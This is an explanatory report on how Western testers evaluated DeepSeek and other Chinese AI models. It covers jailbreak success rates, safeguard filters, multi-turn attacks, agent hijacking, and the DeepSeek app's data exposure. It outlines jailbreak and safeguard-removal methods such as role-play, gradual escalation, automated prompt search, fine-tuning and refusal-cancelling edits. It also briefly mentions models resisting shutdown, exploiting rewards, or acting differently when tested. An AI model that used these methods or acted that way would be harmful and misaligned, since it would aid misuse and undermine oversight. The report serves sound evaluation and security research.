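# Which Risks Western Evaluators Tested in DeepSeek and Other Chinese AI Models

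## What it means to test an AI model for risk

Since January 2025, Western security firms, AI developers, research groups and government institutes have tested Chinese AI models for risk. They have focused mostly on DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that publishes its models for anyone to download. Some testers tried to get a model to explain how to build a weapon. Others traced where the DeepSeek app sent its users' data, compared a model's answers with the Chinese state's positions, or measured how far a model could get with a cyberattack.

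A risk domain is a kind of harm that an evaluation is meant to measure, such as cyberattack, biological weapons or censorship. Testers can ask different questions within one domain. For example, they can test whether a model has enough knowledge of pathogens to be dangerous, or whether it will share that knowledge with a stranger. Readers can easily mistake a result on one question for a result on the other.

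### DeepSeek, R1 and the other Chinese developers

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023, and High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded earlier, owns it. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The free chatbot app released with it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within a week. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's own paper on the model, reports scores roughly level with those of OpenAI's o1, one of the best Western models of the time: 79.8% against o1's 79.2% on a US school mathematics competition, and 71.5% against 75.7% on graduate-level science questions. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stressed that R1 had cost much less to develop than its US rivals, which raised doubts about how well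 American export controls were holding China back.

For evaluators, it mattered more that DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. (Many people call these models "open source", though most releases leave out the training data and code.) *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits R1's release with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier, the level of the most capable systems.

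Other Chinese developers have since done the same. Wang (2026), in *China's GenAI race shifts to open source ecosystems*, groups DeepSeek with Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models; Alibaba, the e-commerce company, which makes Qwen; and Z.ai, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University and makes GLM. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that K3 came third in overall intelligence on one independent ranking, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site. A still larger successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in November, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

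### What testers can ask

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best, including dangerous things. The tester might give it a hacking exercise or exam questions. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025), for example, used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity from a set designed as a proxy for knowledge of weapons of mass destruction. Such a score is only indirect evidence, because picking the right answer out of four is very different from guiding someone through laboratory work. If the model refuses a question, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have answered, so a good capability test has to overcome refusals first.

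Safeguards are whatever stops a model from giving harmful help, including the refusals a developer trains into the model and the filters or monitoring around it. Testers probe them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. They report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the harmful result. This rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cited tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, a success rate of only 7% per try would produce that figure.

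Agent hijacking is an attack on the user of an AI agent, a model with tools that can read email, open web pages or run code with little supervision. The attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file. If the agent follows them, it might send out the user's passwords or install malicious software. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has made hijacking one of its main subjects. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and took the name CAISSI in 2026. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not consistently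 harder to hijack.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown, even if nobody in the scenario wants harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing both capabilities and propensities that could undermine human control among its priorities. This is difficult to do well because a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now do so more often.

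Tests for censorship don't need an attacker either. The tester asks a question that an ordinary user might ask and checks whether the answer is slanted or missing. CAISI's version is the CCP narrative score, which measures how often a model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points.

Finally, testers can ask where users' data go. To find out, they have to examine the app, its servers, and the laws governing the company that runs them, because prompting the model can't answer this question.

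### The model and the service

A model is a file of numbers, with code to run it. A service is what a company builds around the model, which includes an app or programming interface, servers, stored conversations and usually a filter. Anyone with enough hardware can self-host R1, which means running it on their own computers instead of using the developer's service. Their prompts then never reach DeepSeek or pass through its filter.

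According to Guo and colleagues, that filter checks each user query against a list of keywords. If a query matches, the system sends the conversation and a list of eleven safety standards to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and uses its output to decide whether to retract the answer. To measure the filter's effect, DeepSeek's researchers wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, on subjects from discrimination to drug manufacture. They combined questions at random with templates from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the answers.

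| System | Unsafe answers, plain question (%) | Unsafe answers, with jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, model alone | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |

Two testers could therefore report that jailbreaks work on R1 86% of the time and 4% of the time, and both could be right. The figures for o1, Claude and GPT-4o include whatever filters their developers run, so the fair comparison is with R1 behind its own filter, in the bottom row. Someone deciding what to install on their own server needs the row above it. A drawback of the filter is that the system rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts outright when it was in place. The filter also starts from a keyword list, so a harmful request that avoids the listed words would never reach the reviewing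 model. DeepSeek graded its own system in this test, using its own collection of jailbreaks.

Scores that combine several kinds of harm need similar care, because a reader who sees only the total might overestimate how serious the failures were. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 for safety without the filter and 89.3 with it. Guo and colleagues trace much of R1's weakness there to copyright questions, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World".

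The distinction also matters for censorship. One of the eleven standards requires answers to comply with local policies and laws, so when an answer disappears from the app, the filter may have removed it. A slant that comes from training is part of the weights, so it appears on every computer that runs them.

### Why trained refusals come off

A model gets most of its knowledge from training on an enormous body of text. The developer then trains it further to decline certain requests. An attacker who holds the weights can undo this later training with a small amount of fine-tuning, which is extra training on chosen examples, or with a single edit that cancels the internal pattern behind refusals. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that both methods work because the underlying capabilities remain in the model's parameters. A filter outside the model is even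 easier to defeat, because whoever runs the model can leave it out.

Chinese developers acknowledge that open-weight models can lose their safeguards after release. Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning could compromise R1's safety protections. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, states that malicious actors can remove the safety features from open-weight models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models already fine-tuned to disable safeguards. A developer cannot take back a release, because copies remain on other people's machines.

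Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. But one of those attackers can publish the altered model for everyone else.

One remedy would be to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* tested methods for doing this after training, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. None of the methods met all three requirements: working on a finished model, surviving an attacker's fine-tuning and leaving other skills intact. Keeping harmful material out of the training data looks more promising. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this resists malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added afterwards, though the model may lose some useful abilities.

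A refusal test of an open-weight model shows how it will respond to a casual user. A determined attacker could get closer to the model's full capability, which only a capability test measures.

### Compliance times usefulness

Misuse needs both a willing model and a capable one. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a grading method on this observation: an answer scores zero if the model refuses, and otherwise scores according to how specific and convincing it is. The same idea gives a simple decomposition of misuse risk:

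P(useful harmful answer) = P(model complies) × P(answer is correct and goes beyond what is easily found, given that the model complies)

A tester who reports only attack success rates can rank models by risk in the wrong order. For example, a tester might give two hypothetical models the same 100 dangerous requests. Model A answers 80 of them, an attack success rate of 80%. But it is a weak model, and only one in twenty of its answers is both correct and more than a search engine would have found, which makes 4 useful harmful answers. Model B answers only 20 requests, a rate of 20%, but half of its answers meet the same standard, which makes 10.

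If both models are open-weight and someone removes their refusals, A gives 5 useful answers and B gives 50, assuming the answers they used to withhold are as good as the ones they gave. B's safety had depended heavily on refusals that an attacker could remove.

The calculation leaves out how many people ask and how bad each harm would be. It can also mislead if the two factors come from different sets of questions. For example, if a model answers freely about lock-picking but refuses everything about viruses, multiplying its average compliance rate by its score on a virology exam would not describe its actual behavior.

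Of the two factors, usefulness is much harder to measure. Judging whether a weapon design would work takes an expert, and few testers have access to one. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless subjects, such as school mathematics, where anyone can check the answer. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of the originals. They call the loss, as a fraction of the original accuracy, the "jailbreak tax". Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. Others, which heavily rewrote the request, got past the refusals but cut accuracy by up to 92%.

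Jailbreak studies that count every non-refusal as a success don't measure whether the answers are useful. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. They also compared automatic graders with human ones on 1,361 answers, scored from 0 to 1. A grader that only searched for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, while their own grader was off by about 0.01. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also found that the choice of grader can change whether a jailbreak is judged to have worked.

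Even a good grader usually doesn't check whether an answer goes beyond what is easily found, which is the last part of the formula. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Most jailbreak benchmarks cannot detect it. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would do no harm. A model that answers all of them shows that it will comply, but it gives an attacker little that they couldn't find in an hour of searching.

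## Jailbreak tests of DeepSeek-R1 by security firms

Security firms started publishing jailbreaks of R1 a week after its release. Cisco, the American networking company, published the best-known result on 31 January 2025. Its researchers attacked R1 with 50 harmful requests and got it to answer all of them. Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm Cisco had bought the year before, ran the test with the University of Pennsylvania.

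### How Cisco ran its test

The requests came from HarmBench, which DeepSeek also used in its own tests. *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced it, argued that earlier tests of automated attacks were too narrow and too hard to compare. The paper set out a common set of requests and a common way of grading the answers, and reported tests of 18 attack methods on 33 models. According to Gizmodo, one kind of request gives the model information about a person and asks for a script that would make that person believe a conspiracy theory.

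According to Cisco's post, the 400 requests fall into seven categories. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the categories as cybercrime, misinformation, chemical weapons, copyright violations, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. The researchers drew 50 requests at random, which covered six of the categories.

The testers used an automated algorithm to search for an altered version of each request that the model would answer. Cisco describes the algorithm as an advance on Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an earlier method in which one model writes many versions of a request, drops the least promising and refines the rest. The whole assessment cost less than $50.

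Cisco's attack success rate is the share of requests for which the algorithm eventually found a working jailbreak. Cisco doesn't report the number of tries in its post, so R1 may have refused many times before complying.

The researchers set every model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, to 0. At this setting a model always picks the most likely next word, which makes a test easier to repeat. Cisco calls this the most conservative setting, though it makes a model more predictable and not necessarily more cautious.

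Cisco's researchers judged success using software that detects refusals, and people then verified the jailbreaks. This method shows whether the models complied, but Cisco did not report how useful the answers were.

ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm, but security experts claim* lists rates for all six models, but it mistakenly gives o1-preview's rate, 26%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives the correct rate for Claude, 36%. The counts and intervals below are calculated from the published rates and the sample size of 50.

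| Model | Requests jailbroken, out of 50 | Attack success rate (%) | 95% confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100 | 94–100 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96 | 86–99.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 43 | 86 | 73–94 |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 64 | 49–77 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36 | 23–51 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 13 | 26 | 15–40 |

### What 50 out of 50 supports

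A perfect score on a small sample leaves room for a slightly lower true rate. If the algorithm could jailbreak R1 on a share p of all such requests, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be p^50. Setting that chance to 5% gives the lowest rate that still fits the result reasonably well:

p = 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.94

With 95% confidence, the true attack success rate against R1 is above about 94% when the attacker uses this algorithm and the requests resemble HarmBench's.

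The test is much weaker as a comparison with Llama, which resisted only two requests. If R1 and Llama were equally easy to jailbreak, both refusals would come from the same model half the time, so chance could explain the gap between 100% and 96%. GPT-4o resisted seven requests. If it were as easy to jailbreak as R1, all seven refusals would come from the same model less than 2% of the time, so R1 was probably easier to jailbreak. Claude and o1-preview were both far harder to jailbreak than R1 or Llama, though the test can't reliably rank Claude against o1-preview.

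The test therefore distinguishes weakly guarded models from strongly guarded ones, but it can't show a difference between Chinese and American models, because it included only one Chinese model and the attack success rates for the five American models ranged from 26% to 96%. Techzine argued at the time that R1's lack of safety had nothing to do with China. Readers could easily have missed this point in other coverage, such as Fortune's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025), which compared R1 only with o1-preview, at 26%.

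DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, has a more useful comparison because its jailbreak test also covered Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Jailbreaks got unsafe answers from Qwen 29.7% of the time, about as often as from GPT-4o and far less often than from R1 without its filter. The gap between these two Chinese open-weight models was larger than the gap between Qwen and any American model in the test.

R1 and Llama were the only open-weight models in Cisco's test, and the other four may have been protected by their developers' filters. Cisco doesn't say in its post whether its researchers used R1 through DeepSeek's service, which has a filter, or ran a copy elsewhere. That choice could have greatly changed the result.

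The sample is too small to show which kinds of harm a model is worst at preventing. ITPro reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was especially weak on cybercrime, where 87.5% of the attacks succeeded. With 50 requests spread over six categories, that figure most likely represents seven of eight requests, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. Each model's total also counts every request equally, however serious the harm.

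### Other tests of R1 in early 2025

KELA, a firm that tracks cybercrime, had published its own jailbreaks of R1 four days before Cisco. Fortune (2025) reported that KELA got the model to help with ransomware and to give instructions for making toxins and explosives. One of KELA's methods was to have the model play a character without scruples. Such methods were old, and SecurityWeek noted that other developers had already blocked some of the jailbreaks that worked on R1. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described three further techniques for jailbreaking DeepSeek, including one that escalates gradually over a conversation. Most of its examples involved cybercrime, such as recording a victim's keystrokes and writing targeted phishing emails. These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they work or whether rival models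 would resist them better.

Enkrypt AI, another security firm, compared R1 with o1 and found that R1 was 11 times more likely to produce harmful output, Capacity Media reported. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the firm also found that R1 was highly biased, tended to write insecure code and could be manipulated into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

The 11-fold figure and Cisco's result, in which R1's failure rate was less than four times that of o1-preview, can both be correct because the ratio depends on how strong the attacks are. Under weak attacks, a well-guarded model almost never fails, so even a moderate failure rate in another model is many times higher. Under strong attacks, the well-guarded model fails more often, but the other model's rate can't exceed 100%. If o1 fails 26% of the time, no other model can fail 11 times as often. Without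 the two underlying rates, readers can learn very little from a ratio about how dangerous either model is.

In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), academic researchers found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released the same month as R1. R1's unsafe responses were also more detailed. Of the OpenAI models with earlier results, only the much older GPT-3.5 appeared less safe than R1, and the researchers had not confirmed that result by hand.

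*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of R1's reasoning, shows most clearly how a stronger attack affects such gaps. The researchers took 200 HarmBench requests in six categories, leaving out copyright. They sent the requests first as written, then as jailbreaks that R1 itself had rewritten from them after being shown four existing jailbreaks. They used Llama Guard, Meta's model for recognising harmful text, to judge the answers.

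| Model | Harmful answers, direct request (%) | Harmful answers, with jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0 | 66.0 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5 | 76.0 |
| Google Gemma 2 9B | 0.5 | 73.0 |

Gemma answered only one of 200 direct requests, but under jailbreak attack it did no better than R1. It is by far the best of the four models against casual misuse, but all four are about equally bad against a determined attacker. Both American models here are small open-weight ones, so the result doesn't extend to o1 or Claude, which held up much better in Cisco's test and in DeepSeek's own.

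Even closed models' resistance depends on what customers are allowed to do with them. Three days after Cisco published its results, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported in *Illusory Safety* that attackers could easily remove R1's guardrails. The same was true of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, closed models that customers could fine-tune.

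### The claim that cheap training weakened R1

Cisco's researchers wrote that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". They named three methods: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers; chain-of-thought self-evaluation, in which it checks its own reasoning; and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one.

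The researchers' evidence was R1's score, but as ITPro pointed out, nothing in the test connects that score to the training methods. Cisco's other results count against a simple version of the idea that these methods made R1 easier to jailbreak. OpenAI's o1-preview, also a reasoning model, was the hardest of the six to jailbreak, while Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, did about as badly as R1. Distillation is an especially unlikely cause because Cisco's own post describes it as DeepSeek's way of making smaller models from the large one, which couldn't have weakened the large one.

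A better test is to compare R1 with DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model and gave only R1 the full reasoning training. Several results from this comparison support Cisco:

- In *DeepSeek-R1*, jailbreaks worked on V3 36.4% of the time and on R1 85.9% of the time, both without the filter.
- On direct requests about chemical and biological weapons, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports harmful answers from V3 in 3.6% of cases and from R1 in 46.4%. Those percentages fit 1 and 13 requests out of 28.
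- *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) also rates R1 as riskier than V3. It finds that DeepSeek's models handle direct harmful requests well but give way under jailbreaks.

Part of the gap comes from R1 showing users its reasoning, which can contain harmful details even when the final answer doesn't. In DeepSeek's HarmBench tests without the filter, V3 scored 67 out of 100 for safety. R1 scored 58 when graders saw only its final answers and 35 when they also saw its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, would therefore remove 23 of the 32 points between V3 and R1.

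Tests of later DeepSeek models, however, suggest that reasoning training does not inevitably weaken safeguards. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from a Chinese evaluation project, tried 96 jailbreak prompts on updated versions of V3 and R1. The prompts worked 66.7% of the time on the March 2025 version of V3 and 39.6% of the time on the May 2025 version of R1. For V3.1, a later model that can answer with or without reasoning, the rate was 34.4% without reasoning and 25.0% with it.

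A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put less effort into safety training than its American rivals, though it did do some. *DeepSeek-R1* describes 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, which the company used to train a model that rewards safe answers. But DeepSeek added the rewards for general helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage. Its researchers explain that with more of these steps, the model may learn to exploit the reward instead of improving. This is a problem with the training method, so the two explanations overlap somewhat.

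To separate these explanations, someone would have to train several copies of one base model, some with the reasoning training and some without, all with the same safety data. Another set would get the same reasoning training but different amounts of safety data. Running the same attacks on every copy would then show which change mattered. A cheaper approach would be to attack DeepSeek's intermediate versions of R1. If Cisco is right, resistance should fall during the reasoning stages. If DeepSeek mostly neglected safety, resistance should be low from the start and rise once safety rewards are introduced. Neither experiment would show that low cost was to blame, because V3 and R1 share an inexpensive base. Cost matters only if DeepSeek saved money by skimping on safety work, and none of these results shows that it did.

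### How the measure has aged

HarmBench tests are single-turn, meaning the attacker sends one message and the tester judges one reply. Cisco's algorithm could try many versions of that message, but it never continued the exchange after a reply. Real attackers can start with a harmless question and gradually escalate, or split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. Cisco's researchers have since moved to multi-turn tests, in which the attacker reacts to the model's replies.

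In November 2025, Chang, Conley and colleagues tested eight open-weight models for Cisco in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. They gave each model 1,024 single prompts. For the multi-turn tests, they wrote 96 harmful goals and had an attacking model pursue each one with five strategies, typically over five to ten turns.

| Model | Developer's country | Single-turn success (%) | Multi-turn success (%) |
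|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | France | 22.0 | 92.8 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | US | 16.7 | 87.0 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | China | 12.7 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18.1 | 79.7 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | US | 6.4 | 54.2 |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5-Air | China | 7.4 | 48.4 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | US | 6.4 | 39.7 |
| Google Gemma 3 1B | US | 15.3 | 25.9 |

On single prompts, all eight models looked fairly safe, and Qwen3 looked safer than Gemma. In multi-turn conversations, attackers succeeded against Qwen3 more than three times as often as against Gemma. Models from different countries are mixed throughout the table. A French and an American model did worse than all three Chinese models, and GLM-4.5-Air did better than Microsoft's Phi-4.

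Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to the developers' priorities. They note that Meta leaves much of the safety work to whoever builds on its models, and that the technical reports of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral don't discuss safety or security. For DeepSeek they cite the V3 report, but the company's R1 paper has a long safety section. They credit Gemma's low multi-turn rate to Google's emphasis on safety. That may be right, but this version of Gemma has only one billion parameters, against 671 billion for DeepSeek's model, and may be too weak to carry out a harmful task over a long conversation.

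The exact rates are also uncertain. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. Cisco warns of false positives and negatives, and says repeating the runs might not give identical results. A stronger attacking model might well have produced higher rates.

In *Proprietary Problems* (May 2026), Conley and Chang ran the same kind of comparison on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the lowest rate, and 88.3% against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, the highest. The success rate rose from 18.1% on single prompts to 73.4% in conversation for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from 2.7% to 24.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. All five Claude models stayed between 11% and 16%. The closed Western models covered nearly the whole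 range found in open-weight models six months earlier. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Conley and Chang used different prompts and counted individual attacks, with an average of almost five per conversation.

A model's single-turn score was a poor guide to its multi-turn score, whether the single-turn score was good or bad. Amazon's three Nova models were among the weakest on single prompts, with attack success rates of 34% to 65%, but did much better in multi-turn conversations. Grok's multi-turn rate fell by half, to 43.5%, when the testers switched reasoning on, further evidence that reasoning doesn't by itself make a model easier to jailbreak. Conley and Chang name HarmBench among the benchmarks that understate the risk from persistent attackers. They also cite research showing that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a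 better score may partly reflect a more capable model. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* describes vulnerability to multi-turn attacks as a structural property of current models, both open and closed.

These reports make Cisco's first result look less exceptional, but they don't show that DeepSeek has caught up with the best-guarded Western models. In *FlagEval Findings Report*, none of the 96 jailbreak prompts worked on Claude Sonnet 4, so the true success rate for such prompts on that model is below about 3%. At least a quarter of the prompts worked on each DeepSeek model. According to NIST, US government testers reported security shortcomings in three DeepSeek models in September 2025. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a public jailbreak written for an older DeepSeek model worked every time on V4 Pro in 2026.

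## Tests of DeepSeek's app, servers and data handling

While Cisco and KELA were jailbreaking R1, other security firms scanned DeepSeek's servers, analyzed its iPhone app and read the code behind its login page. Their findings matter to anyone who uses DeepSeek's own app or website, but almost none apply to people who run the model on their own computers.

### The exposed database

Wiz, an Israeli cloud security firm, announced on 29 January 2025 that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet with no password. Its researchers had found it within minutes. They first mapped DeepSeek's public web addresses, about 30 in all, most of which looked harmless. They then checked for open ports (numbered entry points to a server) other than the two that websites normally use, and found two that led directly to the database.

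Wiz's researchers could send commands to the database from an ordinary web browser. They listed its tables and found one with more than a million log entries, going back to 6 January. The entries included users' chats in plain text, details of DeepSeek's internal systems, and API keys, which work as passwords for software that connects to a service. Anyone who found the database would have had full control of it. Depending on how DeepSeek had configured the server, an intruder might also have been able to copy passwords and files from it. Wiz didn't try this, for ethical reasons.

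DeepSeek closed the database less than an hour after hearing from Wiz, according to Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak, quoted in Satter's Reuters article *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*. Luttwak said the database was so easy to find that Wiz believed others had found it too. Wiz did not say how long the database had been open or how many users it covered. A million log entries could come from far fewer conversations, because one exchange can produce many entries.

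The leak was serious, but it looks like carelessness at a company that had become famous within days. Wiz concluded more broadly that companies were handing sensitive data to young AI firms that often neglected basic security.

### The iPhone app

NowSecure (2025), a Chicago firm that checks mobile apps, ran the DeepSeek app on real Apple devices and inspected the data it stored and sent. The firm published its analysis on 6 February.

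DeepSeek had switched off App Transport Security, an Apple protection that stops apps from sending data over unencrypted connections. When a user first opened the app, it sent details such as the device's language settings and operating system without encryption. Someone watching the network traffic could have read these details, or altered them if they controlled the network. The IT department at the University of Waterloo in Canada independently confirmed the missing encryption and advised staff and students to delete the app.

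NowSecure described unencrypted requests from DeepSeek's app that carried registration and device data. Its summary warned that "sensitive data" travelled unencrypted, which readers could take to mean their chats, but the chat address in its list of those the app contacted uses HTTPS, the standard encrypted connection.

Device data can still be revealing. NowSecure gives the example of two people who ask the same question about nanoparticles. Judging by the device data, one appears to be a student writing a paper. The other is using a new iPad on FirstNet, the mobile network for American emergency services, and that would mark the owner as a possible target for espionage. Collecting enough such details to recognise a device again is called fingerprinting.

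The researchers also found two weaknesses in how the app protected data on the phone:

- It used Triple DES, an outdated encryption method, with a key written into the app. Anyone who extracts that key from one copy can use it on data from any other. When NowSecure traced the function, it was encrypting a user ID that the app had generated.
- A cached file contained a username, a password and encryption keys. An attacker would generally need to have the phone in hand, unlocked, to recover them.

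The app sent device data to Volcengine, a cloud business owned by TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance. It also exchanged data with Intercom, which makes customer-service software. The Volcengine address led to a server in the United States on an American telecoms company's network. NowSecure argued that ByteDance could still transfer the data to China or read it from there. That is plausible, but the researchers could not follow the data past the first server.

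Pixel Envy, a technology blog, observed that the worst of these flaws had little to do with the app's country of origin. NowSecure wrote that many apps collect data in the same way, and called DeepSeek "high profile, but not unique". NowSecure's results also cover only one version of the app, which DeepSeek can update at any time.

### China Mobile code on the login page

Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, examined the website instead. Its chief executive reported in *Security Concerns Rise as DeepSeek's Chatbot Infrastructure Links to China Mobile* (Tsarynny, 2025) that the login page contained heavily disguised code with links to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that was barred from operating in the United States in 2019.

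The Associated Press asked Serge Egelman of UC Berkeley and Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary to check the claim, and both confirmed that the code was there (Tau, 2025, *Researchers link DeepSeek's chatbot to Chinese Mobile*). But neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America. Reardon thought the code was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in.

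The links pointed to China Mobile's identity verification systems, so one innocent explanation is that they let China Mobile customers log in with their phone numbers. Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, found it hard to believe that the code was accidental, but a login option would also be deliberate. Testing the login explanation would require recording logins made inside China with a China Mobile number and comparing them with logins from abroad.

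### What DeepSeek discloses

DeepSeek (2026) states in its current privacy policy, which it updated on 10 February, that it directly collects, processes and stores personal data in China, so learning where it keeps users' chats did not require inspecting the traffic. It uses what people type to train its models, and keeps account data and chats for as long as the account exists, though users can delete their chat history. It also reserves the right to share data with law enforcement and public authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary.

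Accounts of the earlier policies conflict. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes who reviewed a year of regulators' actions, writes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that the December 2024 version did not specify where data was stored and that DeepSeek acknowledged the location in February 2025. But DeepSeek had already named China as the storage location in a July 2024 version, and Tau reported the same disclosure on 5 February 2025, before the update.

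### Whether the Chinese state can demand the data

The legal argument starts from that disclosure. DeepSeek is a Chinese company with servers in China, and China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. The 2021 Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. If the agencies asked for a foreign user's chats, DeepSeek would have little room to refuse, and the user might never find out.

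The argument applies to any chatbot company under Chinese jurisdiction. Moonshot, for example, states in *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026) that it strictly complies with China's Data Security Law.

None of the security firms or regulators discussed here reported that Chinese authorities had obtained DeepSeek users' data. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which ordered government agencies to remove DeepSeek in 2026, wrote only that the data "could produce actionable intelligence". Darin LaHood, a sponsor of a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek stores Americans' information for the Chinese Communist Party's use, but he described that use as "unidentified".

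This lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because an outside tester can follow data to a server but can't see who reads it there. The tests would have produced the same results whether or not the state had access. Christakis notes that DeepSeek has disclosed nothing about possible access by the authorities.

American companies also have to hand over data when the law requires it, and privacy policies commonly include clauses about sharing data with the police. The stronger argument is therefore that an American company can challenge a demand in an independent court, while a Chinese company has no comparable protection against its country's security agencies. A defence contractor has far more to lose from this than someone asking for recipes.

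### Orders from data-protection authorities

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China, and gave the company 20 days to answer. According to Security Affairs, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European rules did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*). The order was directed at DeepSeek's chatbot service, and the Garante kept its investigation open. Christakis reports that the ban was still in force a year later.

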